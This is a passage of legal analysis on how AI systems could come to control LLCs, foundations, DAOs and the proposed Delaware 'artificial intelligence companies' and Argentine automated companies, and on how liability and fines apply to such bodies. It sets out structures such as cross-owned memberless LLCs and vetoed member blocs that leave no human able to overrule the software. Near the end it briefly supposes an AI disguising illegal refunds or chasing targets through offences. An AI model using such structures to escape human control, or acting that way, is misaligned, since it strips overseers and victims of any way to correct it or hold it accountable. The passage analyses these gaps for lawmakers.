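Even if Scherer is right about the fourth step, Bayern has ways around the problem. The founder can create two LLCs, each with only the founder and the other LLC as members, and then leave both. Each LLC is then the other's only member, and no human belongs to either. Delaware's corporation statute stops a corporation from voting its own shares through a company it controls, but LLC statutes typically contain no such rule.

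Alternatively, the founder can keep human members but make them powerless. Bayern imagines paying 1,000 scattered strangers a small sum each to join, under an agreement that nobody can change without the consent of 990 of them. Twenty also promise in advance to vote against everything, though eleven would be enough. That leaves at most 980 votes for any change, too few to end the AI's control. In a more realistic version, four supporters of the project agree that they can interfere with the AI only by unanimous vote.

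These versions should worry a regulator more than the memberless company does, because they do not depend on a disputed reading of any statute. Operating agreements are also private, so an outsider may be unable to tell such a company from an ordinary one. A dishonest founder could name a member who does not exist.

One state that permits AI-directed LLCs might be enough for the whole country. American courts generally apply the law of the state where an entity was formed to questions about its internal governance, so other states are likely to recognize an LLC that is valid where it was formed.

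Other countries are more restrictive. German lawyers have argued since 1915 about whether a GmbH, their equivalent of the LLC, can exist without members. Bayern and colleagues report that the prevailing opinion allows this only for a transitional period before the company dissolves. One of the older objections was that a company with no members has nobody to make its decisions. An AI could largely meet that objection by making them itself. But German law also requires a GmbH's directors to be human, so an AI could not serve as one.

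### Orphan AI

In Bayern's scenario, a founder creates an ownerless entity on purpose, while Fagan considers what should happen if an AI creates one without being asked. The economist Tyler Cowen had suggested that when AI agents produce new agents on their own initiative, nobody owns the new agents, which could then earn untaxed income.

Fagan imagines a corporation, Parent, Inc., that builds a program, Orphan AI, to search patent records for gaps between existing inventions. Parent tells it to generate profit. Orphan AI finds several valuable ideas that nobody has patented, sets up its own company, Orphan, Inc., and sells medical diagnostic software based on those ideas. Under present law, Orphan, Inc. probably could not continue, because a corporation needs human directors and a memberless LLC may not outlast its grace period. Fagan then assumes that legislatures have removed these obstacles.

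Fagan argues that Parent should then own Orphan, Inc. under the doctrine of accession, which gives a new thing to the owner of whatever it is most closely connected to. For example, a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. The comparison is imperfect because a calf needs its mother, while an autonomous program may run for ever on the other side of the world. Fagan prefers the rule for mixed goods, under which whoever supplied the more valuable ingredient owns the product. Parent supplied Orphan AI, without which there would have been no business. Another reason for Parent to own Orphan, Inc. is that companies would invest less in such programs if they lost whatever the programs produced.

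When nobody can trace the AI to a creator, accession fails, and Fagan would usually apply the rule of first possession, under which a wild animal belongs to whoever catches it. If the program sits on a firm's closed server, the firm should own it. If it runs on a public cloud service, it should go to the first person who gains decrypted access and takes custody, not to the cloud provider, which did nothing to attract it. Where catching the program would cost more than it is worth, a government or charity could offer a bounty. The aim is to find somebody who will pay the taxes and be liable for the damage.

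These rules work better for stray software than for an entity. A calf and a wild animal own nothing, but Orphan, Inc. would own its program, its bank account and its contracts, so somebody who broke into the program would be taking the company's property. Giving Parent the company itself is also awkward if the company was designed to have no ownership interests. The problem is greatest with a foundation, which has no owner by design. Accession might settle who owns the software that directs an endowment, but it would not make that person the owner of the endowment.

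### Boards that must be human

Corporations are harder for an AI to take over than LLCs because of a rule that directors must be human. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires a corporation to have a board of one or more directors, "each of whom shall be a natural person". Fagan finds the same limit across American jurisdictions. Under the Model Business Corporation Act, the shareholders can unanimously abolish the board, but they then control the corporation themselves. A shareholder may be another company, and if Bayern is right, the chain of ownership could end at a memberless LLC rather than a human.

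British companies need at least one human director. In 2015 Parliament passed a ban on appointing any company as a director, but it was still not in force when Bayern and colleagues wrote in 2017. They found fewer restrictions on the limited liability partnership, which has no board and needs only two members, both of which can be companies. If both members left at the same time, the partnership might carry on for a while under an AI. But nobody could sign its accounts, a creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and the registrar could eventually strike it off.

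Corporations must have human managers, while partnerships and LLCs can have legal persons as managers. In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, Rhee (2025) therefore proposes granting personhood to sufficiently advanced AIs but letting them manage only private firms that are not corporations. Rhee argues that corporations have always been more consequential. That is a reasonable description of the past, but the restriction is a weak safeguard because an LLC can hold as much money as a corporation and can also own one.

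Even where the law requires a human director, an AI can still do all the work. Bayern and colleagues describe a Swiss director who lets an autonomous system take every decision because the shareholder has promised to cover any claims. This director resembles the French abbeys' stand-in, who only had to die, except that the director can be personally liable for what the company does. The shareholder's promise protects the director only as far as the shareholder can pay.

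### Foundations: no owner, but somebody in charge

Bayern and colleagues describe something close to a medieval endowment. They imagine a founder like Brewster Kahle, the internet entrepreneur who in 1996 founded the Internet Archive, which preserves copies of web pages, books and music. This founder does not trust future managers to carry on the work and leaves the money to software that will run the archive for ever. Another founder might want grants made by a fixed procedure that no committee could influence.

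Foundation law suits this wish in one respect, because a foundation has no members to remove. The founder therefore does not need Bayern's fourth step or any reading of "such other period". But the law substitutes other checks for the owners who would otherwise supervise the managers, and these checks hinder the AI. They vary considerably between the main forms.

| Form | Is it a legal person? | Who can fill the top post? | Who supervises? |
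|---|---|---|---|
| US charitable corporation | Yes | Human directors | State attorney general |
| US charitable trust | Traditionally not; the trustee owns the fund | A human, or a company with power to act as trustee | Attorney general and courts |
| Swiss foundation | Yes | Human board, normally at least three | Public authority, with some exceptions |
| Liechtenstein foundation | Yes | Council of at least two, which can include companies | Public authority for charitable foundations; mainly the courts for private ones |
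| Cayman foundation company | Yes | Directors, who can be companies | A private supervisor, if there are no members |

Switzerland is the strictest of these. Bayern and colleagues report that only humans can sit on a foundation's board, though some Swiss scholars dispute this, and that a government authority oversees the foundation permanently. The foundation's purpose may be eccentric, but it must benefit somebody, even if only the general public. A foundation whose AI ran an archive for the public would qualify, but one that existed only to keep an AI running might not, because an AI cannot be a beneficiary. The authorities could also insist that the founding deed specify what the AI is to do.

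An American charitable corporation, like a business corporation, needs human directors. A charitable trust is more open to AI control because its trustee can be a company, which in principle could be an LLC controlled by an AI. In practice the LLC would usually need a licence to act as a trustee. If it failed in its duties, a court could appoint another trustee, and the trust would not normally end because it lacked one in the meantime.

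The Cayman Islands foundation company, created by a 2017 statute, comes closest to what the archive's founder wants. It needs no charitable purpose, and it can cease to have members as long as it has a supervisor, who has the right to attend its general meetings and receive reports from the directors. Both the directors and the supervisor can be companies, so a founder could try to fill both posts with AI-controlled LLCs and have one program supervise another. The company must still have a secretary with a local licence to manage companies, and that firm risks its licence if it asks no questions. Liechtenstein has a similar check, since at least one council member usually has to be a licensed professional.

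A founder might therefore use an LLC instead of a foundation for the endowment. One German argument against memberless companies was that they would let people evade the law of foundations. For endowments this is the strongest objection, because a memberless LLC is in effect a foundation without the purpose test, the board or the supervisor. American tax law discourages the structure somewhat. Since 2021 the Internal Revenue Service has required an LLC that applies for charitable status to have only charities or government bodies as members, so one with no members would probably pay tax on its income. That makes the structure expensive for a charity, but it would not deter a founder who cared more about control.

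### Statutes for organisations run by code

Some legislatures have changed their entity laws to accommodate software, though they intended the changes for groups of people. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that pools digital assets and makes decisions through programs on a blockchain, a shared record that no single member controls. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) found that several American states had recently changed their business law to accommodate businesses operated entirely through computer code. Vermont, for example, allows an LLC to provide for its governance "in whole or in part" through blockchain technology.

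Wyoming lets a DAO register as an LLC if its founding articles identify it as one, and the state's original 2021 statute let founders choose management by algorithm. In 2024 the state added a non-profit form, which needs at least 100 members. The Marshall Islands have had a DAO statute since 2022. It covers businesses and non-profits and requires a registered agent in the country. Brooklyn Law School's BLIP Clinic has considered whether an AI could be the managing member of a Wyoming DAO or hold its own membership interest (*BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI*, 2025).

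An AI could more easily gain control through the votes. Many DAOs give a vote to whoever controls a digital token, and an AI with the password to an account can use the token without any legal status. The online essay *legal personhood corporate ownership and formation* calls this "legal personality by proxy" and asks what would happen if most of the voters were AIs. Requiring 100 members would hinder this somewhat if someone checked who the members were. The bills drafted in Delaware and Argentina in 2026 go further than these statutes because they deal with AI-run companies directly.

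### What the bans on AI personhood leave out

Idaho and Utah have moved in the opposite direction, with statutes that prevent courts, agencies and lawmakers from recognising AI, animals, nature or inanimate objects as legal persons. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, describes these statutes as a reaction to campaigns for the rights of animals and rivers and to the prospect of conscious machines, and expects more such laws. The bans settle a question in advance that some scholars would leave open. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, for example, sets out a theory under which today's AI does not qualify for personhood but a future system with morally relevant interests might.

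The bans address the fourth arrangement and have little effect on the other three. In Bayern's scheme the legal person is the LLC, which Idaho and Utah recognise like any other company, and nobody asks a court to treat the software as a person. The same is true of a foundation whose trustees do whatever their AI adviser recommends. A ban should stop an AI from becoming a trustee or from holding a membership interest in its own name, as the Brooklyn clinic proposed. But the founder could give the interest to an LLC that the AI controls, with much the same result.

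A broader ban would have to prohibit AI control of entities, and would be hard to draft. Bayern argues that no clear line separates a business run by software from one in which people follow procedures that software administers. That is true of the intermediate cases, but a legislature could avoid most of them, without regulating the software itself, by requiring every LLC to have a human member with real power to overrule the software.

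## What the Delaware and Argentine bills of 2026 would allow

Delaware's draft law on AI-run companies, dated 2 June 2026, would give every company formed under it exactly one member, with power to alter the AI or close the company. That member could itself be a company, so the draft does not require a human who can overrule the software. Argentina's government sent a bill to Congress on 29 May 2026 that provides for automated companies but would require human administrators for organisations that run on blockchain code. A rival bill in Argentina's lower house would make a named person responsible for each automated company.

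### A company with an AI as its manager

Governor Matt Meyer launched the work with the Delaware Governor's Office's *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025). A regulatory sandbox lets selected firms try something new under relaxed rules and official supervision. The bill that followed, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), has two main chapters. One would set up the sandbox, and the other is a company statute for a new entity, the artificial intelligence company (AIC).

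An AIC's manager must be an AI agent, which the draft defines as software that makes autonomous decisions towards predetermined goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". The agent runs the business and must record each of its actions. The member chooses the agent and funds the company. An AIC can have any lawful purpose except banking, whether for profit or not, so a founder could use one as a grant-making endowment. An AIC would protect the endowment less than a foundation does, because the member can withdraw money as long as the company keeps enough capital, and receives whatever is left when it closes.

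Supporters have described the agent as more independent than the draft makes it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, wrote that an AIC could sue at its agent's direction. John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the project's public-private partnership, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the principal drafter, likewise told the news site Spotlight Delaware that agents could file lawsuits. Under the draft, only the member can bring a claim in the AIC's name to enforce its rights. The member can also inspect every record, change the agent's training and dissolve the AIC at will.

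A determined founder could probably give most of these powers away. The operating agreement cannot change the rule that an AIC without a member dissolves, or a court's power to dissolve an AIC. The draft gives no such protection to the member's own right to dissolve the company, which suggests that the agreement may remove it. The agreement must also summarise how the agent works, and the member must amend it before making any change to the agent that contradicts the summary. Since the agreement can set the conditions for its own amendment, a founder might permanently prevent such changes by writing a detailed summary and making amendment nearly impossible. However, another section allows amendment "at any time", which a judge could cite against this arrangement.

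### Perpetual duration inside a two-year test

Section 81-203 gives an AIC perpetual duration, subject to any limits in other Delaware law, and the sandbox chapter sets such limits. A participant must finish its test within 24 months of registration. The sandbox closes 30 months after it opens, and the whole Act expires 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extends it. Without an extension, a firm that registered more than a year after enactment would have less than 24 months to finish its test.

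When the test period ends, the draft requires the participant to stop offering its service and either perform its continuing obligations or find someone else to perform them. It does not expressly require the participant to dissolve the AIC, and it does not explain what happens to an AIC that still exists when the Act itself expires.

These gaps would matter little in a short experiment, but more if the company statute became permanent. According to Spotlight Delaware, Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting in June that the state wants to move the statute out of the sandbox and into ordinary law if the tests go well. Several of the strictest controls are in the sandbox chapter and would lapse with it unless legislators carried them over.

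| Matter | During the sandbox | Under the company chapter alone |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | A test of up to 24 months | Perpetual |
| First member | A Delaware entity | An individual or a Delaware entity, but not another AIC |
| Trading partners | Entities that have received a warning about the test | Anyone |
| Stopping the agent | The applicant swears that it can terminate the agent | No equivalent |
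| Closure from outside | By the Secretary of State or the Court of Chancery | By the Court of Chancery |

### Who pays when the agent does harm

Many legal wrongs depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, a test that is hard to apply to a company run by software. Section 81-103 therefore presumes that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent holds or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intends its own acts and any results that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen.

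If an agent sold a faulty heater after receiving a test report that described the fault, a burned customer would not have to prove that the software understood the report. The presumption of knowledge could be very broad, since a capable model can derive an enormous number of facts, and the draft does not specify what evidence would rebut it. But the presumption makes only the AIC easier to hold liable, so how much it helps the customer depends on what the AIC owns.

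The member's protection depends on whether the AIC is "adequately capitalized". To qualify, the company must be able to continue in business, have enough capital for what it does and pay its debts on time. Its assets must also exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or securities that are almost as liquid. The Secretary of State would set the minimum, which the draft does not specify.

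Ordinary company law protects owners from a company's debts, but claimants can sometimes get round this by showing that the company was merely the owner's tool. Section 81-303 blocks that argument if the AIC had adequate capital when the harm occurred. For example, a hypothetical AIC with assets of $1 million, including $300,000 in cash, and debts of $600,000 would pass both numerical tests if the minimum were $250,000. If its agent then caused $5 million of damage, the AIC would owe $5.6 million. Its creditors would get about 18 cents on the dollar if they all ranked equally, and the member would owe them nothing.

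The shield is supposed to work that way, but Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton questions whether it would. The draft's rules on capital give at least one reason for doubt. A member must pay in more money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and any creditor can enforce this duty. After the accident, the AIC's debts and minimum capital come to $5.85 million. Read literally, the rule would make the member contribute more than $4.85 million, nearly the whole loss. Yet the draft also provides that a member is not liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would have to decide which provision prevails, and legislators should resolve the conflict before a victim has to sue over it.

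Even if the company has adequate capital, the member is liable for using the AIC to commit fraud or a "willful violation of law". The definition of "willful" includes conduct that the member should have known was prohibited, which is closer to carelessness than the word suggests. The member is also liable for allowing business that the member knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, found the liability shield too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). His criticism is fair if the shield works as Zeberkiewicz intends, because the exceptions do not cover an honest member whose agent causes an expensive accident within the company's stated purpose.

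The state could also have the agent switched off. Each applicant to the sandbox must swear that it has "the technical and operational ability" to terminate its agent when the test ends or officials stop it early. Termination could be a stronger sanction than a fine because it removes the decision-maker rather than just some of its money. But the draft does not require applicants to demonstrate this ability, and officials would depend on them to use it.

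### A member that need not die

An AIC whose only member is a human would dissolve when that person died. Membership ends automatically when a human member dies, and section 81-601 dissolves an AIC that has no member. There is no grace period like those that other states give a memberless LLC. An heir could not simply take over, because a new member's admission takes effect only when the state files an amended certificate.

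The rule about a member's death would hardly matter in the sandbox, because only an entity can apply and the successful applicant becomes the AIC's first member. The company chapter itself allows a member to be a person or an entity, which is how Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe it. An entity's membership ends if it dissolves, stops meeting the criteria for members or gets into certain kinds of financial trouble, such as bankruptcy, so a solvent Delaware company could remain the member for centuries.

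The draft allows any "Delaware limited liability company" to be a member, without requiring that company to have human managers or members. An LLC that joins might therefore have no humans in it, whereas a corporation would at least have a human board.

A memberless LLC of the kind Bayern proposed would therefore seem to qualify for as long as it had not dissolved. Bayern's dispute with Scherer matters here too, and the founder would be risking both companies. If a court held that the LLC had dissolved after its founder left, the AIC would have lost its member and would also dissolve. The duty to top up the AIC's capital is a further obstacle, since the LLC has no owners to ask for more money. An applicant must also prove that it has adequate capital itself, so an empty shell should not get into the sandbox.

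A more careful founder could avoid memberless companies. The draft forbids an AIC to be the member of another AIC, but it does not expressly forbid an AIC to own an LLC that is the member of another AIC. Suppose the founder owns LLC A, which is the member of AIC 1, and LLC B, which is the member of AIC 2. The founder then transfers A to AIC 2 and B to AIC 1. Every company now has a member, but none of the members is human. The certificates would not change, because each names only the AIC's immediate member. The sandbox committee could discover the arrangement by demanding records, but the company chapter would not require anyone to report it.

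The remaining human would be the "member representative", an individual the member designates to act for it. The company must give the representative's name and contact details to its registered agent, the local firm that receives legal papers. By accepting the post, the representative consents to the authority of Delaware's courts in cases about the AIC. The draft does not require the representative to understand the AI agent or have any power to stop it. Nothing happens to the AIC if the representative dies, whereas a lord in France could collect a payment when the abbey's stand-in died.

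Under the Delaware bill, every AIC would owe the state $1,000 a year, and this debt would rank first if the company became insolvent. If an AIC did not pay for three years, the Secretary of State would have to cancel its certificate. A modest annual tax like this raises revenue without depending on deaths, so it answers the old complaint about lost reliefs quite well, but it does not bring in new managers.

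### Who could close an AIC, and who would want to

The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, could dissolve an AIC at the request of a creditor, the Secretary of State or the attorney general. Grounds would include inadequate capital, unlawful activity, acting outside the stated purpose, and having no AI agent for 30 days. In the sandbox, the Secretary of State or a designee could act without going to court if there were reasonable grounds to believe that a participant was about to do something "harmful to the interests of this State or its residents." The participant could appeal to the sandbox committee, which the Secretary of State chairs, but could not use the ordinary procedure for having a judge review agency decisions.

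These powers are ample, but there is less incentive to use them than there was under the mortmain statute of 1279, when a lord who discovered an unlawful gift of land could keep it. A creditor has no reason to press for dissolution once paid, and any surplus goes to the member, not the state. If the AIC has dissolved because it has no member, the draft does not specify who receives the surplus.

The state also has a financial reason to keep AICs in existence. Spotlight Delaware puts the state's income from company taxes and fees at more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told the June meeting that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit". Edward I had a similar conflict of interest, because selling licences for perpetual landholding gave him less reason to prevent it.

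### The political dispute over Delaware's plan

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that trading by autonomous software is already possible and that a ban would not work. They expect this trading to move offshore, beyond the reach of any court, if it has no suitable legal form. An AIC would give injured people a company to sue and would make the agent's conduct traceable. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that studied the plan, argued in June that nobody is clearly accountable when an agent's transaction goes wrong.

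The argument is strongest for software that has no identifiable owner. But the sandbox would admit only established Delaware entities with capital and a contact person. A business that uses an AI agent today is already bound by the contracts the agent makes, so for these applicants an AIC would often replace a larger defendant with a smaller one. The records and the capital requirement are benefits, though a state could require both without offering a liability shield. Stan (2026) also points out in *Delaware AIC* that the case for the plan came from the official who would run it and a founder who helped design it.

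James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer on 26 October 2026. He asked for documents about safety assessments and industry's part in the plan, and warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. The title of his news release, carried by Targeted News Service, refers to "Potential for Harm, Lack of Transparency". He has a point about transparency, because the draft would exempt from the state's freedom of information law many of the records that participants give to regulators (Quinn 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*).

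Meyer's office replied that it was reviewing the letter. Comer may not be able to take the matter much further, because Democrats take control of Congress on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Robert Garcia, a California Democrat, will then chair the committee (Sprunt, 2026, *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records*) and can decide whether to continue the inquiry.

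On 19 November, Quinn described the Delaware plan as a draft that nobody had yet introduced in the legislature. Quinn linked to the June text as the current proposal, so there was no sign of a published revision. Legislators expect to take the plan up in 2027, and it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax and fees.

### Argentina's automated companies

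Argentina's plan began with a much bolder proposal from Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, to let non-human agents form companies, which Argentine law does not allow. He predicted that AI agents would account for 90 per cent of the economy within ten years, the business newspaper El Cronista reported in May 2026. If Argentine law accommodated them, he argued, the country would have 50 million people and 500 million agents, all producing for the world and paying taxes in Argentina.

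Alejandro Rodríguez, a former member of Congress, doubted that Argentina would be the only country competing for these companies. He added that the companies might multiply national output sixfold without creating any jobs. El Cronista also listed practical questions, such as who would go to prison if an AI committed fraud and whether an AI could have its own money to contribute as starting capital.

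Article 14 of the government's bill provides for automated companies, gives them a label to distinguish them from other companies, and makes each one liable for the harm its AI agents cause. A victim could therefore sue the company, but the article does not ensure that the company has enough money to pay.

The bill's provisions on decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), in articles 258 to 265, are more cautious than the minister's speech. A DAO's administrators must be human, and the public register must record their appointment and departure. The founding document must explain how the software ensures that only people whose identity has already been checked can acquire a share. The Argentine state would therefore know when control changed hands, whereas Delaware would not know if someone bought the company behind an AIC's member.

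A DAO's own assets would cover its debts and any damage its code caused. Its administrators would be liable for deliberate wrongdoing, for abusing their powers, and for breaking the law or the organisation's rules. Regulators could ask how the technology worked but would need a court order to see anything protected as intellectual property or a trade secret. In a body run by AI, that could include the code needed to explain a disputed decision.

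Under Article 265, a DAO dissolves if its main program becomes permanently impossible to run, if it permanently loses access to the program through no fault of its members, or if someone changes the program so that it no longer identifies the members properly. None of these events depends on a human death, so a DAO that maintained its software and kept proper records of its members could outlive all its founders, though it would still need human administrators.

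### A human post that must not stay empty

The rival bill, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also accepts automated companies, whose ordinary operations run partly or wholly on AI without human employees. It gives them full legal personality and limited liability, but each must always have at least one responsible person living in Argentina. That person answers for the lawful operation of the system and for the company's duties to tax authorities, workers and consumers.

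If the company leaves the post empty for more than 30 days, the bill also removes its limited liability for obligations that arise during the vacancy. The managers and members who allowed the vacancy must pay those debts personally. Suppose the responsible person dies and the company takes 60 days to appoint a replacement. If its software causes a large loss on day 50, the victim can pursue those managers and members, even after the company fills the post.

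This is a much better use of a human stand-in than Delaware's member representative, because the owners have a strong reason to keep the post filled. But they can still choose someone with no money and little influence over the software. The bill partly deals with this by requiring larger or riskier automated companies to insure against the damage their systems cause. These companies must also keep records from which an authority or a court can reconstruct important automated decisions.

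SIMOSO would also make Bayern's schemes harder to hide. It requires every company to identify the humans who hold more than 10 per cent of its capital or votes or who control it by any other means, and forbids using corporate or technological layers to avoid this. If a DAO operates anonymously, anyone who in practice governed its software or benefited from its activity is liable without limit. But the ownership rule assumes that some human is ultimately in control. If a founder had given an AI full control of a company, the authorities could refuse to register it or deny it limited liability, but they might find no human who currently controls it.

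Under the bill, a company could still last for ever if its articles allowed its term to renew automatically. Its officers would need reappointment to stay in their posts indefinitely, and each of their terms would last at most three financial years unless the articles provided otherwise. The members would therefore have a regular chance to replace the human officers, but the bill sets no comparable term for the AI system that runs the company.

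## Penalties: what can be done to a body with no one to imprison

The responsible person under Argentina's rival bill may be unable to pay, and a foundation in another country may not have one. A court must then act against the body itself. Blackstone taught that a corporation could not commit a crime "in its corporate capacity", though its members could as individuals. The US Supreme Court rejected this rule in 1909, in a case about the price of shipping sugar, after other American courts had already abandoned it.

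### How a railway came to be guilty of a crime

In 1904 the published railway rate for sugar from New York to Detroit was usually 23 cents per 100 pounds. Managers of the New York Central railway agreed to refund five cents of it to keep a Detroit dealer from sending his sugar by water. The Elkins Act of 1903 made such rebates an offence and treated what a railway's officers and agents did in their jobs as the railway's own acts. A jury convicted the company, which was fined a total of $108,000, and its assistant traffic manager, who was fined a total of $6,000.

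The company appealed, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld its conviction in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). Its lawyers had argued that the crime could not be the company's because no board could lawfully authorise a crime, and that the fine would take money from innocent shareholders. The judges replied that companies already had to pay damages when employees did wrong in the course of their work, even against orders, and that a criminal fine went "only a step farther". Where an offence consists of deliberately doing what a statute forbids, a court can attribute to the corporation the "knowledge and purposes" of agents acting within their authority. The judges accepted that a corporation could not by its nature commit some crimes, but they rejected a general immunity from prosecution as an "old and exploded doctrine".

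They also had a practical reason. Laws against rebates had failed when only individuals could be punished, because the railway kept the benefit whatever happened to its staff.

Later in 1909 the U.S. Supreme Court considered a law on margarine dealers that prescribed both a fine and imprisonment. The Union Supply Company argued that because it could not be imprisoned, it should not be fined either, but the Court disagreed. In 1913 the Court held that Congress could "personify the company so far as to collect a fine" from the assets of Adams Express, a large business that had never become a corporation, so a legislature can evidently treat a fund of money as a defendant.

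Hasnas (2010), in *The Discordance of New York Central Jazz*, calls the 1909 decision a serious mistake because criminal law should not punish one person for another's guilt. The objection is strong if a conviction is supposed to express blame. It applies less clearly to a foundation run by software, where there may be no guilty person whose blame the court is shifting. The penalty then works more like a price or a safety measure, and the main question is whether it changes what the foundation does.

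### Whose purpose counts when software decides

The rule in *New York Central* depends on a human employee whose knowledge and purpose the court can attribute to the company. Suppose an AI system had set the railway's rates and refunded the five cents on its own initiative. The Elkins Act covered any "officer, agent or other person" acting for the railway, and software is not a person. If no manager knew about the refunds, the court would have no guilty purpose to attribute to the railway, even though the railway would still have kept its customer.

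A prosecutor could look further back for a manager who told the system to keep customers by any means, or who read its reports and did nothing. There will usually be such a person if the body has an active human board, but there may not be one in a foundation whose founder died decades ago.

Fines and civil penalties that require no guilty mind avoid the difficulty, but many corporate offences do require one. A legislature can fill the gap by statute, as Delaware's draft does by presuming that an AI agent intends the foreseeable results of its acts. Courts could perhaps develop a similar rule. The judge in the sugar case let the jury infer guilt from evidence that the managers had hidden the payments, including a letter marked private and confidential, a roundabout bank draft and a book of entries that disappeared. An AI system that disguised refunds might leave equally good evidence in its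 logs. The court would then lack only a rule for attributing the disguise to the company. There is some support for one in a treatise that the judges quoted, according to which a corporation that can "level mountains, fill up valleys" and run trains can also intend to do so.

A related problem in civil claims is that a defendant might argue that the AI acted by itself and so broke the chain of causation between the defendant's conduct and the harm. California barred this argument in AB 316, which the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) calls a "simple but powerful guardrail". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) had warned that learning systems can behave in ways their developers do not foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply rules based on foreseeability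 and blame. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI may not assert that it autonomously caused the harm.

AB 316 is simple, but its power is harder to judge. The California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) called the bill "largely preemptive" because no defendant had yet tested the defence it bars in court. The same analysis gives the example of a firm that skips safety tests on its navigation software, which then accelerates at a road closure and injures a pedestrian. Under AB 316 the firm cannot blame the software's "decision" to accelerate, but the pedestrian must still show that the firm was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury. The law also expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, so TechNet, an association of technology executives,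 overstated the bill's effect when it objected that firms would be liable whether or not they were at fault.

AB 316 would improve a victim's chance of winning a case against an AI-directed foundation. The foundation uses the AI, so it could not blame the AI for the harm, and the developer might be a second defendant with money of its own. But if the developer has closed and the foundation has almost no assets, the victim can win and still collect very little.

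### Why a larger fine may make no difference

Economists generally assume that an offender compares the gain from an offence with the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A corporation can never pay more than it has. Breaking the law therefore pays when

**G > p × min(F, A)**

where G is the gain, p is the chance that the authorities discover the offence and prove it, F is the fine and A is the value of the assets a court can reach. The term min(F, A) stands for whichever of F and A is smaller.

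A hypothetical AI-directed company has $5 million and could gain $10 million from an offence, with a 20 per cent chance of conviction. The fine would have to be $50 million for the expected penalty to equal the gain (0.2 × $50 million = $10 million). But a court could collect only the company's $5 million, so the expected loss is $1 million (0.2 × $5 million), and the company comes out $9 million ahead on average. A fine of $500 million would have the same effect. Better policing alone would not solve the problem, since a company certain to be convicted would lose $5 million and still gain $10 million.

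This calculation assumes that the $10 million is gone when the court acts. If the company still holds it, the court can take $15 million and the expected loss rises to $3 million. The offence would then stop being profitable once the chance of conviction reached two-thirds. A foundation is well placed to avoid this larger loss because it can quickly spend the gain on its purpose. Recovering money from hundreds of schools or clinics that received grants in good faith would be difficult and unpopular.

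The law professor John Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, named this problem the "deterrence trap": the fine needed to deter a crime can be more than the company is able to pay. In one of his examples, a company worth $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime with an 8 per cent risk of being caught. For the expected penalty to equal the gain, the fine would have to be $12.5 million, which is more than the company is worth.

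The trap matters most when detection is unlikely, and Coffee thought that corporate crime is usually easy to hide. Someone who buys a toxic product, for example, may never connect it with an illness. He considered price-fixing less typical of corporate crime than economists supposed, because it involves many firms and a new competitor can expose it. Fines are often lower than the law allows. In *Crime and the Corporation*, Coffee (2022) argues that corporate criminal liability "largely fails" today, partly because prosecutors agree to defer or avoid charges and companies receive generous credit for compliance programmes that did not work.

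One remedy Coffee examined in 1981 was an "equity fine", which a company pays in newly issued shares instead of cash. Since the shares carry a claim on future profits, they can be worth much more than the company's cash. A foundation, the main kind of body at issue here, has no shares, so this remedy would not work on it.

A well-funded endowment avoids the trap as long as it keeps its money in the same body that takes the risks. An endowment of $1 billion could easily pay a $50 million fine. A judge's reluctance is the more likely obstacle. Coffee observed that severe fines pass through a corporation to people who did nothing wrong, and that courts hold back for this reason. In his examples these people were mainly shareholders, but for a foundation that funds children's hospitals they would be patients.

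### What prison adds

Prison gives the law a second way to prevent the offence, because a human manager has to be willing to commit it. Suppose that the decision in the $5 million company belongs to a manager who would receive a bonus of $500,000, and that going to prison would be as bad for her as losing $5 million. At a 20 per cent chance of conviction, her expected cost is $1 million, twice the bonus. She therefore refuses, and the offence does not happen, even though it would still earn the company $9 million on average, less the bonus.

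The company could offer her more. A bonus of $2 million would reverse her calculation and leave the company with an average profit of $7 million. But prosecutors can use large unexplained payments as evidence, and some people would refuse at any price. If an AI system makes the decision instead, no one weighs a personal gain against a personal risk, and only the company's own gain and loss matter.

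Replacing managers would also remove some causes of crime. In Coffee's account, most serious safety and environmental offences begin with middle managers who are given a profit target by head office and left to work out how to meet it. He describes a manager facing a 40 per cent chance of discovery if he breaks the rules and a 50 per cent chance of dismissal if he follows them. Breaking the rules may be in the manager's interest even though it is against the company's. Software has no mortgage or career to protect, so an AI-run body might avoid offences of this kind. That depends on how people train and instruct it, because a system rewarded only for hitting targets could behave in the same way without any fear of dismissal.

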